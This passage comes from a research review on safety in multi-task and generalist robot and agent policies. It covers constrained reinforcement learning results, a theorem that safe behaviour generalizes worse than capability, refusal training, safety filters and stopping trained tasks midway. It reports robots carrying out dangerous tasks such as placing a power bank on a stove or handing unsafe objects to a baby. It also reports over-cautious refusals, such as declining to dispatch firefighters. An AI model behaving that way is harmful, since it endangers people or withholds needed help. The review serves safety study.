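| CMTDD | 64 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 0 |
| MTCDT | 108 | 22.2 | 37.0 | 3 |
| MTCOptiDICE | 178 | 39.8 | 57.4 | 8 |
| CMTDiff | 247 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 5 |
| CDCP | 270 | 23.1 | 25.2 | 1 |

CDCP earned the most reward and exceeded the limit on only one task, by less than the variation between runs. MTCPQ, which relies on pessimistic cost estimates, stayed safe but earned almost no reward. These results only partly support the explanation based on estimation errors, because CMTDiff, which like CDCP generates actions without cost estimates, exceeded the limit on five tasks.

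Guan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that interference affects safety. When they removed the part of CDCP that balances gradients, its reward fell, and its average cost fluctuated and ended slightly above the limit. Removing the task descriptions and examples had a similar effect on reward and cost.

Even the full method offers weak protection on individual runs. On hard roads with sparse traffic, its average cost was 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.3. If costs were spread symmetrically around the average, nearly half the runs exceeded 25. The results also come from the best version of the policy saved during each training run, so they may overstate how well a typical version performs.

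Few studies vary the number of tasks and also measure violations. *CORMA* (2026) tests policies under two or three constraints at once, but having several constraints is different from having several tasks. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner can pursue several objectives without any violations during learning if it is given a policy already known to be safe, but all the objectives belong to a single environment.

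Guan and colleagues provide a small comparison almost by accident. In a separate experiment on new tasks, they trained on only six of the nine, leaving out dense traffic. Costs on the sparse-traffic tasks can therefore be compared:

| Road, with sparse traffic | CMTDiff, 6 tasks | CMTDiff, 9 tasks | CDCP, 6 tasks | CDCP, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Medium | 22.0 | 22.4 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
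| Hard | 26.4 | 31.1 | 24.5 | 24.9 |

CMTDiff's costs rose on all three roads as the number of tasks increased, while CDCP's hardly changed. The differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the three added tasks were only busier versions of the same roads. The results weakly suggest that breadth can increase violations and that the training method can limit the increase, but they are far from demonstrating either.

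### When to split a shared policy

Falling performance on the worst task is a reason to consider splitting a policy, even if the average looks acceptable. *Fabrica* (2025) compared three levels of sharing on seven multi-part assemblies in simulation. Specialists for individual parts completed 91 percent of steps on average without intervention, policies shared within one assembly completed 89 percent, and a single policy for everything completed 79 percent. Results varied by assembly. On one, all three approaches achieved about 99 percent. On another, sharing within the assembly raised success from 84 to 97 percent. On a third, success fell from 91 percent to 70 with sharing within the assembly and to 61 with full sharing. A developer could reasonably use separate policies for individual parts only on the third assembly.

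Violations concentrated in a few tasks are another warning. MTCDT's average cost of 22.2 was within the limit, but its cost exceeded the limit on all three easy roads, where it also earned the most reward. Before splitting off such tasks, a developer should train a specialist on one of them with the same data. If the specialist also exceeds the limit, the problem is in the task, the data or the training method, and splitting won't fix it. The same test helps developers avoid splitting off a task like NUGUS, which depends on the others.

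Gradient conflict is harder to interpret, because some conflict is normal while a network is learning quickly. Kong and colleagues found that conflict rose early in training, while scores were still improving quickly, and that progress slowed sharply once conflict peaked. They got the best results by freezing the shared core at about that point and then training separate experts. Freezing the core much earlier left it with too little shared knowledge, and training it for longer also lowered the final score. Conflict is therefore a better reason to split if it stays high after progress has stalled.

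After a policy is split into specialists, a router has to choose the right one for each task. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the router's mistakes hurt performance more as the number of experts grew. A wrong choice could also be dangerous, as with the two dishwasher racks. If the robot can't reliably tell its tasks apart, a cautious shared policy may be safer than two excellent specialists.

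## Checking whether safe behavior carries over to new tasks

However the company divides its policies, the robot will eventually face a task it wasn't trained on. Suppose people have shown it how to put away plates, mugs and pans while keeping clear of anyone on the floor. An owner then asks it to put away a bread knife. The robot may find the right drawer but swing the knife past a toddler on the way.

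Some AI safety researchers expect ability to carry over to new situations better than safe behavior does. *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that an AI system could master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being explicitly trained on its most skilled feats, and that its alignment would then prove shallow. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* attributes this difference to neural network training's preference for simple solutions. That preference makes "acting smart" likely to generalize, but the post argues that it does less for acting in line with human values.

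Those arguments concern very capable future systems. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) make a related argument that they could test on small systems. They argue that the relationship between a task and how to do it safely is more complex than the relationship between a task and how to do it at all. If so, a robot could learn to do its training tasks perfectly safely and still, on a new task, be worse at staying safe than at completing the task.

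### Copying a safe teacher and an unsafe one

Slutzky and colleagues study imitation learning, in which a student network learns to output the same action as a teacher, given the task and the current situation. They train one student to copy a teacher that ignores safety and another to copy a teacher that does the same tasks safely. They then measure how much each student's actions differ from its teacher's, both on new runs of the training tasks and on unseen tasks. They compare these differences rather than rewards because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable.

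Some of their safe teachers avoid risk by staying out of banned states, which is a constraint in the sense used so far. The others handle risk by keeping their performance high when something disturbs the system. This is closer to robustness, since it puts no separate limit on harm.

A safe teacher can be harder to copy because its actions may change abruptly from one task to the next. For example, a toddler may be sitting between the robot and a row of drawers. A robot that ignores the toddler heads straight for the target drawer, so a target two centimetres further right shifts its path by at most two centimetres. A careful robot goes around the toddler on whichever side is shorter, and the same change in target can switch its route to the other side, moving its path by perhaps a metre. When that happens, a student that has seen only the first drawer will make a much larger error copying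 the careful robot than copying the careless one.

The Lipschitz constant measures the steepest change of this kind. If $K(Q)$ is the right controller for task $Q$, the constant is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\|K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1-Q_2\|}.$$

With a constant of 5, changing the task by 0.1 changes the controller by at most 0.5.

A simple student might reuse the controller from the nearest training task. Its error could be as large as the constant times the distance to that task. If the constant is five times larger, the training tasks have to be five times closer together to keep the same guarantee. That takes five times as many tasks if tasks vary in one way, and $5^5=3{,}125$ times as many if they vary in five. In this worst case, a safety requirement increases the number of training tasks needed by much more for a broad family of tasks than for a narrow one.

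### What the theorem proves

The theorem of Slutzky and colleagues covers linear systems, which follow the rule

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. Each step adds a penalty of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$, where $Q$ sets the penalty for each departure of the state from zero and $R$ sets the penalty for acting. Only $Q$ differs between tasks.

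The unsafe teacher minimizes the expected cost when disturbances are random and average out to zero. The safe teacher minimizes the cost under the worst possible disturbances whose squares add up to no more than a fixed total. Control engineers call this $H_\infty$ robustness. In both cases, the best action is a matrix times the state, $u_t=K(Q)x_t$, so learning to do any task means learning how $K$ depends on $Q$. The theorem states that

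$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\geq\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\,\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The norm $\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ can stretch any state. The alignment factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when actions are strongest and take the least effort in the direction where disturbances fade most slowly.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- The system settles quickly without help, with $\|A\|$ below $1/(1+\sqrt2+\sqrt2\,\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)$.
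- $A$, $B$ and $D$ are symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$, so the system splits into independent one-dimensional ones.
- In at least one of the best-aligned directions, neither $A$ nor $D$ is zero.

In a one-dimensional example, the state could be the tilt of a tray the robot is carrying, and $Q$ could be a single number $q$ that is higher for crystal than for stoneware. The state coefficient $a$ is the share of the tilt that remains after one step if the robot does nothing. If $B$ and $R$ are both 1, the alignment factor is 1 and the guaranteed ratio is $1/(6a)$.

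We can also calculate the true ratio in the one-dimensional case. The safe controller is $-q/(1-a)$ for small $q$, so its slope has size $1/(1-a)$. The unsafe controller is steepest at $q=0$, where its slope has size $a/(1-a^2)$. Dividing the first size by the second gives a ratio of $(1+a)/a$.

| State coefficient $a$ | Ratio guaranteed by the theorem | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 21 |
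| 0.10 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 5 |

At 0.25, the theorem guarantees only that the safe constant is at least two thirds of the unsafe one, so it doesn't prove a gap. There is still a fivefold gap, which shows that the bound is loose. Above about 0.26, the first assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. This rules out many physical systems, since an object that stays where the robot puts it has a coefficient of 1. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the constants numerically for random systems that violated the assumptions, with $\|A\|$ up to 0.7, and the safe controller consistently had the larger constant.

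The Lipschitz constant can also exaggerate the difficulty, because it reflects only the steepest part of the relationship. With $a=0.05$, raising $q$ from 0 to 0.0475 moves the safe controller from 0 to −0.05 and the unsafe one only to about −0.0023. The safe controller then stays at −0.05 for the remaining 95 percent of the possible values of $q$, because it already cancels all the tilt left over from the previous step, while the unsafe controller keeps drifting to about −0.025. A student trained on evenly spaced tasks might therefore learn most of the safe controller more easily than the unsafe one.

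### The three experiments

Slutzky and colleagues first tested linear systems with ten state variables. The students trained on 800 tasks and faced 200 new ones.

They then simulated a small quadcopter that had two seconds to fly to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and the other withstood an adversary that could push the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. Students learned from flights to 30 targets, and the researchers tested them on 10 others.

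The last experiment used a language agent that creates and updates customer records in a web browser. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. For example, the rules required it to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. The student, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, was trained on the teacher's actions in 24 kinds of task without seeing the rules. It was then tested on six new kinds.

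In the table, errors for the linear system and the quadcopter are squared errors relative to the squared size of the teacher's action, in parts per 10,000. For customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on new runs of training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
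| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

On unseen targets, the typical quadcopter error was about 12 or 14 percent of the action's size with a safe teacher and 5 percent with the unsafe one. For the language agent, the students' errors on the training examples were also close, at 1.4 and 1.0 percent. Poor learning of the training tasks therefore can't explain these gaps.

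Difficulty copying the safe teacher may explain part of the gap in some larger linear systems. In another version of that experiment, students predicted the whole controller from $Q$. With 20 state variables, the error on training tasks was 188 for the safe teacher and 46 for the unsafe one, so the safe teacher was harder to copy even on familiar tasks.

The ten-variable form of that version also gives a rough idea of whether more tasks would help. Its students trained on 64,000 tasks instead of 800, and their error on unseen tasks was 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the unsafe one. With the safe teacher, the error was about two thirds lower than with 800 tasks, but still about 90 times the error with the unsafe teacher. The comparison between 800 and 64,000 tasks is loose because the students in the two versions predicted different things.

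### Copying errors and actual harm

These results are good evidence that the safe teachers' behavior was harder to extend to new tasks, but much weaker evidence that the students would cause more harm. A quadcopter could differ from its teacher by 12 percent and still miss every cube, while a 1 percent difference beside a cube could make it hit the cube. The quadcopter students also never flew in these tests. The researchers compared their actions with the teacher's at points along the teacher's flights, so the results don't show whether a student would correct its mistakes or let them build up.

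The exact-match measure is especially hard to interpret for the language agent because a student that warns the user in slightly different words gets the same score as one that gives no warning. Wording alone probably can't explain the whole gap, since the two students did about equally well on new runs of familiar tasks, but suitable wording may depend on the task. Slutzky and colleagues had automatic checks for rule violations, and comparing violations would have revealed more about safety.

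The agent was also small, and it had to infer the rules from examples, whereas a company would normally give a customer-records agent the rules in its instructions. With those instructions, a larger model might recognize a nine-digit phone number in an unfamiliar form without a demonstration. All three experiments also used imitation, so they don't show what happens when an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions.

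In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents by trial and error to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, and measured the outcomes directly. The goal stayed the same, but each patient's body responded differently. They tried eight methods designed to respect safety constraints, training each agent on a single patient and testing it on other patients.

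Seven of the eight methods kept blood glucose within the recommended range 83 to 89 percent of the time for the training patients, but only 74 to 78 percent of the time for unseen patients. All seven met the researchers' targets for time in range and clinical risk on the training patients but missed both targets on the unseen patients. The eighth method performed poorly on both groups.

Slutzky and colleagues cite this study among their examples of safety failing to carry over, including cases where ability does. The study shows that safety failed, but it can't show that safety transferred worse than ability, because time in range measures both. It also doesn't suggest that breadth caused the drop, since each policy was trained on only one patient, and training on a more varied group might have reduced the drop.

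Checking the agent's actions before it took them recovered some of the loss. A model fitted to the individual patient predicted blood glucose up to two hours ahead, and the system made an action less likely if the predicted levels were dangerous. With constrained policy optimization, a standard method, the check raised unseen patients' time in range by 4.7 percentage points for type 1 diabetes and 13.5 points for type 2 with an insulin pump. The check was less reliable for type 2 without a pump, where glucose levels varied more under three of the eight methods.

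### When safety does carry over

Experiments with larger language agents are more encouraging. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 72 tasks that used simulated tools, and tested them on 72 others. In one task, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete files, and the agent has to infer that it should keep the important ones. The models learned from pairs of recorded runs, one clearly safer than the other.

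This made the models much safer on the unseen tasks, and 84 percent of the gain survived further training for helpfulness. Plaut tested the trained models only on unseen tasks, so we don't know how much safer, if at all, they would be on familiar ones.

Other training methods have produced similar results. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* trained agents to make a plan, check it, and then either act or refuse. On tests unlike the training data, this training cut harmful behavior by up to half without making the agents worse at harmless tasks. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that safety learned with one kind of software tool carried over to eight others.

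These findings are compatible with the theorem if some safe behaviors depend on the task more than others. Asking the user before deleting anything is much the same action whatever the files are, so its Lipschitz constant is low, whereas flying around a particular set of cubes requires a different path for every target. A company might therefore expect that a robot's habit of stopping when someone comes close will transfer well, but that its skill at carrying a knife through a crowded kitchen will transfer badly. None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of behavior.

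Plaut's results suggest that relying on general caution may make models less helpful. Across all the training setups, safer models tended to be less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77 percent of the variation ($R^2=0.77$). Training for both safety and helpfulness at once produced a result on the same line. The training data included runs that scored well on both, often because the agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options, but the models did not learn to do this consistently.

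Caution can also be the wrong response. In another task, a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and Plaut points out that refusing could be one of the least safe things to do.

### What to test before trusting a specialist

A specialist with few possible tasks can avoid much of this problem. On new flights to familiar targets, the quadcopter students' error stayed below 1 part in 10,000 even with the safe teachers. If a restaurant has one dishwasher, one set of crockery and a closed washing-up room, the company can demonstrate safe behavior in every arrangement the robot is likely to meet. The robot will then mostly face new runs of tasks it has already been shown.

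However, most specialists will face more tasks than a company can demonstrate, even if they have only one job. The diabetes agents had one job and failed when the patient changed. A generalist faces the same problem over a far larger range of tasks. It may also have learned more about knives and toddlers, but none of these studies measured whether such knowledge makes up for the larger range.

The company should therefore keep some whole tasks out of training and use them for testing. Testing only on new runs of familiar tasks would have made the two customer-records agents look almost equally good. The unseen tasks should vary the goal, the surroundings and the safety limits separately. Slutzky and colleagues changed only the goals, and Kwon and colleagues changed only the patients' responses. A robot could pass both kinds of test and still fail in a new household with a stricter limit.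 Stopping should also be dangerous in some of the tests, so that a robot can't pass by doing nothing.

The robot should carry out each test task itself while testers count violations and completed tasks. They should also score each run as a whole, in addition to averaging scores on separate criteria. According to TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea examined 660 runs by AI agents in customer service, office work and personal assistance. The best model met about 85 percent of the correctness criteria and 84 percent of the safety criteria, but only 40 percent of its runs were both fully correct and fully safe.

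Testing on a few unseen tasks can reveal a failure, but a statistical guarantee requires many more. If the robot breaks its limits only on unseen tasks, the company can add demonstrations of similar tasks or a check that runs while the robot is in use. If it also breaks them on familiar tasks, the problem is more likely to be in the demonstrations or the training method.

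## Adapting a generalist robot policy to one job

The quadcopter students learned one kind of job from one teacher. The dishwasher robot's controller, by contrast, learns from images and text on the web and from demonstrations of many other chores before the company shows it a dishwasher. This earlier training could make the finished specialist better at its job, safer, both or neither. Researchers have measured its effect on task success much more carefully than its effect on safety.

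### How the model turns images into movements

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design of a vision-language-action model. One encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers, and another does the same with the instruction. The model then combines the lists, and a decoder turns the result into an action. Developers usually take the encoders from models already trained on web data, so the robot may recognize a wine glass even if no robot demonstration included one.

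The TRI team's policies have a similar design, with a smaller language encoder than most, and control two arms. For each prediction, the network receives images from up to six cameras, the positions of the grippers and an instruction. It outputs 20 numbers for each of the next 16 time steps, which set the position, orientation and grip of both hands. The robot carries out eight of these steps, at ten per second, before the network predicts again. If a toddler reaches in just after a prediction, the policy may not react for 0.8 seconds.

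The network learns to produce these movements by removing noise, a method called diffusion. Training takes a demonstrated movement $A$, adds random noise $n$ and asks the network $f_\theta$ to guess the noise. It minimizes

$$\left\|\,n-f_\theta(O,\;A+n,\;k)\right\|^2$$

where $O$ is what the robot observed, including the instruction, and $k$ indicates how strong the noise is. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise the network predicts until a usable movement remains. This works well when demonstrators disagree. If half of them moved a plate around the left side of a glass and half around the right, a network that learned the average would drive the plate into the glass.

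The formula has no constraint and rewards the network only for copying people, so the robot learns caution only as much as the demonstrators showed it in situations like the one it faces.

Fine-tuning to one job usually keeps the same formula and changes the data. The TRI team pretrained on about 123 million examples, counting repeats, then fine-tuned for a real task on about 10 million examples of that task. Fine-tuning adjusted the weights in steps one-fifteenth as large as in pretraining, which helps preserve what the network already learned. Many developers go further and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes most of the weights and trains only a small set of added ones.

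### Comparing the result with a single-task policy

In the TRI team's comparison, the people supervising the real robots didn't know which policy was in control, and the order was random. Each policy attempted each real task 50 times under each set of conditions. On average, the fine-tuned policies beat policies trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, even on tasks missing from pretraining. In one of these, setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them. In simulation, fine-tuning matched training from scratch with less than 30 percent of the data.

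The team also varied the pretraining data, using a quarter of its own tasks, then half, then all of them, and finally adding outside data. When demonstrations of the new job were scarce, each addition improved the fine-tuned policy. When demonstrations were plentiful, less pretraining could be enough. As in *Openpi Comet*, the variety and quantity of data increased together.

The general policy was less impressive before fine-tuning. It did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation and worse than them on real robots under ordinary conditions. The team attributes this partly to the small language encoder. They also found a data-processing error in the pretraining after completing the tests.

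In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked how much the last stage of specialization matters. They tested models on 30 tabletop tasks with four types of real robot, running each task ten times. The average success rate across five entries was 22 percent. The best entry, which used a separate fine-tuned copy of π0.5 for each task, succeeded 43.7 percent of the time. π0.5 is an open model from the company Physical Intelligence. A version of it that shared fine-tuning among tasks succeeded 17.7 percent of the time.

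Interference of the kind that hurt the *AutoMate* policy may explain some of this large gap, but so may differences in training. The separate copies each learned from up to 1,000 demonstrations of their task, while the shared version had only about 50 for each task. Different people also trained the two versions. The shared version did better on four tasks (clearing a table, opening a drawer, shredding paper and wiping a table), but only by one or two runs out of ten, which could easily be luck.

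Yakefu and colleagues also found that the person arranging the objects can change the score. Testers who wanted a model to do well gradually moved a box toward the positions where the robot tended to succeed. Testers for the benchmark now line up objects with a reference image. A company that tests its own dishwasher robot has the same incentive and could use the same precaution.

Like the TRI team, Yakefu and colleagues don't count harm separately. They deduct half a point for each retry, but a robot that chips a bowl while finishing the job could still get a full score.

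### Misunderstood instructions

A generalist has to work out which job its owner wants. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 simulated tasks, using models that had learned from real-robot demonstrations but had not trained on the test tasks. The best model, π0.5, had a success rate of 28.0 percent. This fell to 15.3 percent when the researchers made the instructions vaguer but kept the scene and the goal the same. For the household robot, a comparable change might be from "put the mugs in the cupboard" to "tidy up".

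A robot that misunderstands an instruction can also do something nobody asked for. In one run that counted as a success, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange, the wrong object, in the bin. An owner would mind this mistake more if the object were a phone.

The company can largely avoid vague instructions by giving its specialist a single fixed command, worded as it was in fine-tuning, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot will do only that job. Many of the TRI team's demonstrations began with a pause while the operator got ready. When the team removed the pauses, single-task policies improved in simulation, but the general policy became more likely to begin the wrong task. A network trained only on dishwashers hasn't learned any other tasks, so this failure does come from breadth.

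Other weaknesses reported in *RoboLab* have no obvious connection to breadth. On two easy tasks, π0.5 succeeded in at least 90 percent of runs under unusual lighting, but in only 60 percent when the researchers moved the camera on the robot's wrist. A single-task policy also learns from a camera in a particular position. Yang and colleagues didn't test a single-task policy, so it is unclear which kind would be affected more by moving the camera.

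### The same movement in a dangerous place

A robot that interprets its instruction correctly may still do something dangerous. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and dangerous simulated tasks that need nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. Because the movements are so similar, a robot that completes the safe task and avoids the dangerous one probably has the skill to do both.

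Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no dangerous instructions. As training went on, the models completed more of the safe tasks and more of the dangerous ones. Some increase in dangerous tasks was bound to happen, since a robot has to learn to place an object before it can place one on a stove. The more worrying result is that the two rates stayed close together. By the end, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the dangerous ones.

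The models' clumsiness made them look safer than they were. Chen and colleagues recorded whether each robot reached a position from which harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. π0 did so in 61 percent of the dangerous runs, nearly twice as often as it completed the task. Counting only completed tasks can also rank models wrongly on safety. On the socket task, the model NORA finished slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34 percent of runs compared with 36) but reached such a position more often (62 percent compared with 46).

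The remedy they tested is to demonstrate refusals. For each dangerous instruction, software generated a movement in which the robot approaches the work area and then returns to its resting position. They mixed equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Dangerous runs reaching the brink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
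| VLA-Adapter, simulated | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | With refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, simulated | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, simulated | With refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| π0, real arm | Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% | not reported |
| π0, real arm | With refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% | not reported |

This is a large improvement with almost no loss of useful work. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or an unsafe one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robots had partly learned to recognize surface features of the dangerous scenes. On the real arm, however, dangerous handovers to a soft mannequin fell from 82 percent to zero. Refusal training also requires someone to think of the hazards to demonstrate.

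These results weaken one argument for starting with a generalist, which is that its pretraining already covers knives and toddlers. Chen and colleagues tested a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on the same kinds of scene, and it flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard. They suggest that training on actions may suppress or bypass similar knowledge inside a robot's own model. The evidence is indirect because the model that flagged the hazards wasn't the one controlling the arm. Still, π0 handed over the dangerous object in 82 of 100 trials despite its broad pretraining, so any knowledge of hazards it had gained there had little effect on its actions.

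### Putting the safety limit into fine-tuning

Refusals teach the robot which jobs to decline. A dishwasher robot also has to do a permitted job without hitting things, and developers can train for that with a constraint. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, fine-tunes by trial and reward and adjusts a penalty as it goes:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]-d\right)$$

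Here $d$ is the permitted average cost, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The weight rises when the robot's average cost is above $d$ and falls when it is below.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) points out three problems with this approach. First, the weight can swing back and forth during training and is sensitive to the settings a developer chooses. Second, the limit applies only to the average cost. Third, the penalty applies everywhere, which can make the robot overly cautious even when it has plenty of room.

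Their method, also called ShieldVLA, trains a second network to estimate how bad things will get. Let $\ell(s)$ be the safety margin in situation $s$, which is negative during a violation. The network estimates

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\;\min_{t\geq 0}\;\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t),$$

the worst margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the robot is carrying a plate past a glass. Continuing straight would give margins of 10, 4, −2 and 5 centimetres, and curving away would give 10, 6, 3 and 7. Ignoring the discount $\gamma$, the worst margins are −2 and 3. The average margin on the straight path is 4.25, so a method that looked only at the average would miss the collision.

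The estimate then determines what training optimizes. If the robot's intended action looks safe, training optimizes the reward without applying the penalty. If the action looks unsafe, training leaves out the reward and adjusts the action toward safety.

The robot needs a safety margin for every moment, but labeling them all by hand would take too long. ShieldVLA uses a vision-language model to rate each image on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving toward it. It calibrates these ratings with one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The finished robot works without the rating model.

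Tayal and Nambi compared the methods in five simulated environments. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal with no violations.

| Environment | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Safety cost, SafeVLA | Safety cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Driving a small indoor robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Navigating a house | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
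| Fetching objects | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Success rates rise by an average of 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi report a 57 percent lower safety cost, but the reductions in the individual environments average about 47 percent. SafeVLA was itself a big improvement on fine-tuning without any constraint, which produced a cost of 45 on the arm task and a success rate of 10 percent.

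ShieldVLA's robots were still far from reliable. On the arm task, more than half the runs missed the goal or broke a limit. The method also depends on good ratings. When Tayal and Nambi replaced them with a simple signal for whether a collision had occurred, the robot became safer but much less successful in two of four environments. Rating models with fewer than 8 billion weights did badly on rare situations. New colors and lighting together raised the small indoor robot's safety cost from 6.9 to 10.7, although SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.7.

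Both methods learn what is unsafe from situations that come close to it. Tayal and Nambi say that theirs needs enough experience of these situations, which is hard to get where accidents are rare. *SafeDojo* (2026) argues that constrained training without a predictive model needs a lot of experience and explores unsafely. It instead has the robot practice in a learned video simulation that predicts how unsafe its actions would be. A company using SafeVLA or ShieldVLA should train in a simulator, since neither method keeps every policy it tries within the safety limit.

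### Correcting movements as they happen

A company can also leave the model alone and check its movements before the robot carries them out. Hu and colleagues built a layer of this kind, called AEGIS. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the most dangerous obstacle. Other software finds that object in the depth images and wraps it in an ellipsoid, with another around the robot's hand. The layer then replaces the model's movement $u_{\text{model}}$ with the closest one that satisfies a speed limit:

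$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{model}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\geq-10h$$

Here $h$ is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and $\dot h$ is how fast it is changing. The hand can approach a glass at up to 50 centimetres a second when it is five centimetres away, and at up to 10 centimetres a second when it is one centimetre away. The limit falls to zero as the distance does.

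In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles in awkward places, adding the layer to π0.5 raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. The success rate also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, partly because the robot knocked over fewer things in front of the objects it needed. Without the layer, at least 40 percent of runs must have succeeded despite a collision, because 57.8 percent succeeded and only 17.1 percent were collision-free.

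Nearly a third of runs still had a collision, even though the layer comes with a proof that the hand won't hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the software has found the right object and that the ellipsoid covers all of it. Hu and colleagues traced most of the remaining collisions to mistakes in identifying the object or fitting the ellipsoid around it. Others happened because the layer protects only the hand, not parts such as the elbow.

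Avoiding an obstacle can also move the robot somewhere its training didn't cover, such as unusually high above the table. The policy may then behave erratically and never return to the job. On long tasks, the layer raised the share of collision-free runs from 16.5 to 59.8 percent, but the success rate fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent.

A layer based on distance can't detect that a knife is the wrong thing to hand to a baby. Chen and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-32B could catch that kind of danger and freeze the robot before it caused harm. Across the seven kinds of hazard, it caught 77 percent of dangerous tasks on average and wrongly stopped 10 percent of safe ones. But it wrongly stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category, and it caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

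### Stopping a task already under way

Freezing is sensible for a robot that hasn't started a task, but one already holding a bottle needs to stop without dropping it. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (November 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that many methods for blocking a task fail once the task is under way. In simulation, they let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task and then handed control to policies trained not to do it. Some of these policies never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time they took over halfway through.

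The likely reason is that a policy that learns to refuse at the start may get little practice with the middle of the task. Liu and colleagues fill this gap by taking demonstrations of the forbidden task and replacing the action at every moment with an instruction to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. They then train on

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forbidden}}\left|\hat A-A_{\text{hold}}\right|+\mathbb{E}_{\text{permitted}}\left|\hat A-A\right|$$

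where $\hat A$ is the policy's action, $A_{\text{hold}}$ is the holding action and $A$ is what the demonstrator did. The second term preserves the robot's other skills. Without it, success on permitted tasks fell to zero.

After a takeover, the original policy completed the forbidden task 99.7 percent of the time, and the new training reduced this to 1.3 percent. It also eliminated drops and falls, which had occurred in 12.1 percent of runs. Success at permitted tasks fell by two points to 96.9 percent on one set of tasks and by one point to 93.1 percent on another.

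Earlier methods often blocked the task but caused other accidents. Training a policy to move away from the forbidden demonstrations cut completion to 12.2 percent, but drops and falls rose to 16.3 percent, and the policy sent extreme commands to the arm in every run. Refusals modeled on those of Chen and colleagues did better, with 11.6 percent completion and 4.1 percent drops and falls.

These results come from simulations with one base model and one training run per setting. Liu and colleagues used only tasks in which holding still is safe, which they checked before training by scripting the robot to hold still. For other tasks, they suggest teaching different responses, such as putting the object down, but they haven't tested these. The method forbids a particular task permanently, so it doesn't help when a permitted task becomes dangerous, as when a toddler walks up to the open dishwasher.

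### What breadth adds to the difficulty

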